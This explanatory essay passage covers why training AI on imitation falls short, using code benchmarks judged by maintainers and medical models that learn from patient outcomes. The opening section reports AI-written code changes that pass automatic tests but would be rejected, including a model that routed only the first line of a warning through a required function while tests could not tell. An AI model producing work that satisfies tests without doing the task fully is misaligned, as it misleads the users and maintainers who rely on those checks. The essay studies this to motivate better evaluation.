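An attack can demonstrate that code is insecure, but poorly organised code may cause no trouble until someone has to change it months later. In open-source projects, maintainers usually judge how maintainable code is when they decide whether to merge a proposed change. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades fixes with automatic tests. They would have rejected many of the changes that passed the tests.

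Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that involved sending every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two versions, as with the database queries. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

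FrontierCode tests whether the program works, whether the change touches only what it needs to, and whether it follows the project's conventions. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes before the repair doesn't detect the problem. A language model follows written instructions to judge qualities such as readability. Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse a change that failed it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

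Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, more security work and 43% more blockers. It also tests thoroughness. If the user reports a bug that also exists in related code, the agent should fix it in both places. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of changes that clear every blocker must be at least as high as these scores, because an acceptable change can still lose marks for style.

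The stricter criteria also separated models that had looked similar. Grok 4.7 trailed Opus 5.5 by seven points on the previous version and by 17 on the new one.

In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. Cognition's reviewers often found unusual cases that the accepted code handled badly, and in one project they found a security vulnerability. A model trained to imitate accepted changes would learn these faults too, even though skilled maintainers had approved the code. The higher standard came from asking maintainers to spend more than 40 hours on each task, which they could never do for an ordinary change.

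### Can better checks close the gap?

For security, it is reasonable to attribute these failures to incomplete checks and to expect that developers can keep adding more. Le and colleagues wrote FALCON's rules from a public catalogue of software weaknesses, without tuning them to the benchmarks. Once somebody has written the rule for SQL injection, it works for any program that queries a database. Checking an example cost about nine cents in model fees with GPT-5.2 as the final judge. The fixed rules incur no fees, although running the code takes time.

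Maintainability takes much more work to check, because many of its criteria, such as the rule about long warnings, apply to only one project. At 40 hours per task, the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours. At that rate, one person working full-time would need about 13 years to prepare 655 tasks, the number Le and colleagues trained on, and about 480 years to prepare SecCoderX's 24,000. Developers who want to train on such criteria will presumably have language models write most of them, as they already do for medical rubrics, and will face the same problems with omissions and easy points.

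Stricter checks also make success rarer during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change has to clear ten blockers and a model clears each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. It clears all ten 11% of the time, and a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 84% of the time. With 14 blockers, the success rate falls to 4% and only 51% of groups contain a success. The model learns nothing from the other groups. Partial credit avoids this but again lets easy points offset serious faults.

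Even for security, coverage remains a problem. A program that FALCON judges secure is only one in which no probe exposed a flaw. The attacker can try kinds of attack that the 21 rules don't cover, and during repairs the language-model judge may detect one that succeeds. During training, however, a flaw that breaks none of the rules and doesn't crash the program carries no penalty, so training doesn't push the model to write it less often than its demonstrators did.

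## Learning from patient outcomes instead of doctors' decisions

A developer can attack a program as often as necessary to check whether it is secure, but nobody can test a treatment that freely, because testing it means giving it to patients. However, hospital records show which treatment each patient received and often whether the patient recovered, so a model could in principle learn from the results of doctors' decisions instead of copying the decisions.

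### What clinical notes leave out

The simplest way to train a medical model on hospital notes is to have it predict the treatment plan from the symptoms, test results and assessment in each note. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, argues that this can't solve the patient's problem, which is to find the treatment with the best expected result, because the training only rewards agreement with the doctor. Weisenthal's running example is statins, drugs that lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes. If a medical community prescribes them on cholesterol levels alone, a model that imitates it will do the same, even if this is poor care, because nothing in the training depends on which patients later had heart attacks. The model may also discuss evidence as fluently as doctors do in their notes, which makes the problem harder to notice.

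As with voting, always picking the most likely plan would remove doctors' individual slips but keep the habits they share.

Weisenthal's alternative is to add the patient's result to the objective. Let π be the model's way of choosing treatments, π̂ an imitation of the doctors, and U the value of the result to the patient. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \lambda\, d(\pi, \hat\pi)$$

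where d measures how far the model departs from the doctors and λ sets the penalty for doing so. Training on comparisons has the same structure, with a rater's preference in place of the patient's result.

U is hard to obtain. For statins, Weisenthal suggests looking ten years ahead in a patient's notes for heart attacks, side effects and how the patient felt about them. By then some patients have moved away, and the treatments on offer may have changed. Patients also differ in how much they mind side effects, so the same result can be worth more to one than to another.

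### Why treated patients may die more often

Even complete records show only what happened under the treatment the patient received. To learn whether another treatment would have been better, a model has to compare different patients, and doctors don't choose treatments at random.

Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. With 1,000 patients of each kind, the records show these deaths:

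| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 240 of 800 | 10 of 200 | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Untreated | 80 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet treated patients die more often because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

A model that learned from the totals would withhold the drug from everyone, and 25% of patients would die. Under the doctors' actual decisions, 20.5% die. An imitator that always makes the doctors' most common choice would treat every severe case and no mild ones, and 20% would die. The best policy is to treat everyone, in which case 17.5% would die. In this example, learning from outcomes is therefore better than imitation if done correctly, but worse if done carelessly.

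The correction is to compare like with like. If z stands for the confounders, here severity, then

$$P(\text{death}\mid do(t)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{death}\mid t,z)$$

do(t) means assigning treatment t to every patient. Treating everyone gives 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%, and treating nobody gives 25%.

An equivalent method reweights the records to estimate how a new policy π would have done, using data from doctors who followed a policy π₀:

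$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(t\mid z)}{\pi_0(t\mid z)}\,U\right]$$

To estimate the death rate if everyone were treated, we count each treated severe patient 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated mild patient 1/0.2 = 5 times, and leave out the untreated patients. The weighted deaths are 240 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 350 out of 2,000, which is 17.5% again.

Both methods require the records to include every confounder. If the doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and didn't write it down, every treated patient would get a weight of 2, and the estimate for treating everyone would go back to 25%. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help, and as Weisenthal points out, you can't tell from the data alone that a confounder is missing. A note is a legal document that should justify the treatment, so in theory it includes all the reasons for the treatment,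 but some notes are much more thorough than others.

The records must also contain patients who received each treatment. If no doctor had given the drug to a mild patient, there would be no deaths to reweight. This is a particular problem for shared errors, because the more doctors agree, the less evidence their records contain that they are wrong. Guidelines worsen the problem by making practice more uniform, as Weisenthal notes.

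A randomised trial solves both problems. When a coin flip assigns the treatment, severe and mild cases are equally likely to receive it, so nobody has to record severity to get the average effect right. But no hospital could let a model experiment on patients the way a Go program plays millions of bad moves to find out what happens. Weisenthal considers this barrier more ethical than technological. Experimenting on simulated patients would avoid this barrier, but human bodies and habits don't follow fixed rules as Go does.

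### Diagnosis from patients' pain

Diagnosis avoids some of these difficulties because whether a patient has a disease doesn't depend on what the doctor decided. If there is a way to check for the disease without relying on the doctor's opinion, a developer can train a model on the result.

Radiologists, for example, grade the severity of knee arthritis on X-rays from 0 to 4 using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Many patients with low grades have severe pain, and doctors may conclude that it has a cause outside the knee, such as stress. To test this conclusion, researchers trained a neural network to predict how much pain American patients reported, using only their X-rays. They trained it on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others.

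They also made use of the radiologists' work. The loss for each knee was

$$(Y-\hat Y)^2 + \lambda\sum_j (C_j-\hat C_j)^2$$

where Y is the pain score and the C_j are the radiologists' grade and 18 other features they had scored on the images. Hats mark the network's predictions. The second term encourages the network to learn medically meaningful features, but the researchers chose among versions of the network only by how well they predicted pain.

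The network explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade, and the grade added nothing significant once the network's prediction was known. The difference mattered most for patients the old scale served badly, including Black patients, whose pain scores were worse by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Differences in the radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of that gap, and differences in the network's predictions for 43%. Much of the pain that the grades left unexplained therefore seems to have a visible cause in the knee.

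The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, which suggests it wasn't just recognising a patient's race and guessing the pain from that. Networks trained without any Black patients explained only about half as much of the gap as networks trained on diverse samples of the same size.

Reported pain is still a noisy label, and the network left most of its variation unexplained. The researchers estimated that using the network's measure of severity would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%, but they had no data on whether those patients would benefit. A better label improved the diagnosis, but deciding whom to operate on is a treatment question, with all the difficulties described above.

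### Whom to test for a heart attack

Sometimes the better label exists only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied this problem using 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital, in which doctors had to decide whether to test for a blocked artery in the heart. They trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blockage, using 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived. They compared the model's predictions with the doctors' choices in patients left out of the training data.

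Finding unnecessary tests was fairly simple because the records included the test results. Among tested patients, 1% of those in the lowest tenth of predicted risk needed treatment, compared with 55% of those in the highest tenth. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

Patients whom doctors should have tested but didn't were harder to identify. Doctors tested only 38% of the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons for not testing the rest, such as a normal electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), which the model didn't have. If the predictions were right, testing the untested high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, while doctors had found only 266 in the same data. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for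 every one of the highest-risk untested patients. Following the original predictions would have led to far too many tests.

They therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, then checked what had happened to them. Among untested patients in the two highest-risk groups, 8.3% died or had another serious heart problem within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk reaches 2%. The rate was 4.3% even among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG. This suggests that doctors had missed the danger, because if they had recognised it but thought these patients too frail to treat, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

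Some emergency shifts tested more patients than others, which also created a natural experiment. High-risk patients who arrived on the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die in the following year than those on the shifts that tested least. Across all patients, there was no significant difference. Patients on different shifts looked similar in nearly every respect the researchers could check, although they were not randomly assigned. The number of missed patients is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number that doctors currently test.

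The doctors also made systematic mistakes that a model trained to imitate them would repeat. They gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain and too little to many weaker clues. The statistical model that best predicted whom they tested used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. The extra information in the larger model helped predict the results but had almost no relation to the doctors' choices, so a model trained to copy those choices would probably not have learned to use it.

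A model that applied the doctors' own judgement more consistently, as Goldberg's equations did, would still make these mistakes. Choosing which doctors to learn from by how often they test wouldn't fix them either. Doctors who order fewer tests waste less money on low-risk patients, but they also miss more high-risk ones.

### Breast screening

The strongest evidence that such a system can improve on usual care comes from a large randomised trial in breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also finds the best evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

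The trial used a program called Transpara, which gives each mammogram a risk score and marks suspicious areas. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) report in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* that the version in the trial learned from more than 200,000 mammograms. These included over 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a tissue sample, and earlier false negatives, presumably mammograms that radiologists had judged clear in patients who were later found to have cancer. The false negatives are especially valuable for exceeding typical practice, because a model trained to copy the radiologists would have learned to classify them as normal. According to a summary of the program's US regulatory filing on Innolitics's website, the training data also included benign abnormalities and normal tissue.

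Biopsy labels have their own selection problem because doctors take a biopsy only when something looks suspicious. An undetected cancer may therefore be labeled as normal tissue in the training data. It is unclear how the developers dealt with this, because the full details of the data are proprietary.

In Sweden, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading supported by the AI program Transpara. With Transpara, the program's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the image, and the radiologists could see the areas it had marked.

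| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They matter because finding more cancers at screening helps patients only if some of those cancers would have caused harm. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but it did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

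The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but needs some care too. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, gives the trial's detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity is approximately the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55}\approx 80.5\%, \qquad \frac{5.0}{5.0+1.76}\approx 74.0\%$$

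If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, finding 6.4 at screening would still have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if none of the extra cancers the program found would have surfaced before the next screening.

The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were invasive but still small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Lehnen and colleagues' study of 15,356 German women gives some reason for caution. All nine invasive cancers that only Transpara detected were of a lower-risk type, while the 13 cancers it missed included four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. In the Swedish trial, however, women screened with AI had 43 interval cancers of the more dangerous types, compared with 59 among those screened without it.

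In the German study, Transpara flagged 102 of the 115 known cancers, more than an average radiologist (about 88) but slightly fewer than the usual pair of radiologists (105). Adding it as a third reader found ten more cancers but increased the number of women called back for further examination from 689 to 838. The Swedish arrangement instead reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to the expert panel.

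### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, is a much harder case because the model has to choose a treatment. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital. Doctors give fluids through a vein and, if blood pressure stays too low, drugs called vasopressors to raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between the two is still debated, so developers have no settled standard to imitate or write into a rubric.

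Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, published in 2018, to learn the balance from past cases. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it works. The training data covered 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, and for each block the program assigned the patient to one of 750 states and suggested a dose of fluid and of a vasopressor. It used reinforcement learning, but unlike AlphaGo Zero it couldn't try out its own choices, so it had to learn from the doses doctors had already given.

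The main result was that patients died less often when their doctors' doses matched the program's suggestions. This doesn't show that following the program would improve outcomes, though *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* concludes from it that such systems exceed the lifetime experience of human doctors many times over in doing so. In the earlier example, suppose a program recommended withholding the drug from everyone. Patients whose doctors happened to withhold it died 16% of the time, and the others died 25% of the time. But if every doctor withheld it, the death rate would rise from 20.5% to 25%.

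The AI Clinician used far more information than this imaginary program, since its states reflected many clinical and laboratory measurements. But patients in the same state can still differ in ways that a doctor at the bedside notices, and those differences may affect both the dose they receive and their chance of survival.

Reweighting the records is also much less reliable for a series of decisions than for a single one, because the weights multiply. For a patient with n blocks, the weight is

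$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

where s_i is the patient's state in block i and a_i is the dose the doctor gave. Suppose that in every block, doctors choose the program's preferred dose half the time. Over two days, or 12 blocks, only one patient in 4,096 would receive the program's treatment throughout. That is about four of the 17,083. Each of those four would have a weight of 4,096 and everybody else a weight of zero, so a single death would change the estimated death rate by about 24 percentage points. A program that departs further from typical practice matches even fewer patients, which makes the most interesting recommendations the hardest to evaluate.

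Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, describe this field as facing a "severe evaluation challenge" in judging both individual treatments during training and the final policy. They propose a reward that combines the main factors in sepsis deaths with indicators from treatment guidelines. This gives the model feedback long before the patient recovers or dies. The guideline indicators also bring back some of the standard practice that learning from outcomes was supposed to test, although a guideline may be a better standard than an average doctor's habits.

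Later work has examined the AI Clinician's safety and its influence on doctors. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and used them to assess the system. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* used 24 patient scenarios to test how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect prescribing, and some scenarios deliberately included doses that differed from what doctors had given. Both studies are useful before a clinical trial, but they can't show whether patients survive more often. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, says that such systems still need careful attention to causes and prospective evaluation (tests on new patients) before hospitals use them.

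### Using outcomes that others have measured

Trials have already measured the effects of many treatments, so a model doesn't have to learn all of them from raw records. The results reach language models through textbooks, guidelines and lists of drug interactions. Weisenthal accepts that learning from these sources can be useful but considers it indirect, like asking a chatbot to guess the average blood pressure of the people in a room when someone could measure it. Still, the trials behind a guideline have dealt with confounding in a way that isn't possible with hospital records.

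The model also has to apply what it has read. A drug may be the right choice for a disease but dangerous for a patient taking a medicine that interacts with it. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) introduces ClinPivot, a test built around such cases. Each question describes a patient with a disease and adds a detail, such as an allergy or a second illness, that may rule out an otherwise suitable drug. The model picks a treatment from a list. The correct answers come from a database that records what each drug treats and when doctors should avoid it.

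Six large models scored between 93% and 96% on MedQA's exam questions, but only between 62% and 69% on ClinPivot. The rankings also changed, with DeepSeek-R1 coming second on MedQA and second from last on ClinPivot. None of the six is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may be out of date. Some of the gap may also come from errors in the answer key, since Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the database has missing links and outdated information.

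The training experiment is more informative because it kept the facts the same and changed only how the examples presented them. One version of the training data contained factual questions, and the other contained questions that required treatment decisions, like those in ClinPivot. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is the share of relevant cases in which the model avoided a drug that the patient's details ruled out.

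| Fine-tuning data | MedQA | ClinPivot | Avoided the ruled-out drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1% | 62.5% | 41.4% |
| Factual questions | 92.1% | 61.1% | 39.9% |
| Treatment decisions | 95.7% | 70.9% | 61.8% |

Training the model on factual questions improved its exam score but made its decisions slightly worse. Training it on decisions improved both, apparently because it got better at using facts that the version trained on factual questions had also seen.

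The decision examples had the same format as the test and came from the same kind of database, which probably explains part of the gain. The improvement on MedQA suggests that the model learned more than the format, but the MedQA scores are puzzling. Even before fine-tuning, the model scored about 21 points higher than the same-size Qwen3 model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, so the two studies must have used different versions of the model or tested it differently.

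Decision training also lowered the model's score on a test of general instruction following from 74.6% to 66.7%. Mixing in an equal amount of general training data brought that score back up to 72.9% and lowered the model's ClinPivot score by less than one point.

If the database records the danger, Cho and colleagues' labels can correct a doctor's habit of prescribing a drug to patients who shouldn't have it, but they can't show which of two permitted drugs keeps more patients alive. Even if most doctors choose the worse one, the database may still list both as suitable, and training on it wouldn't teach a model to prefer the better drug.
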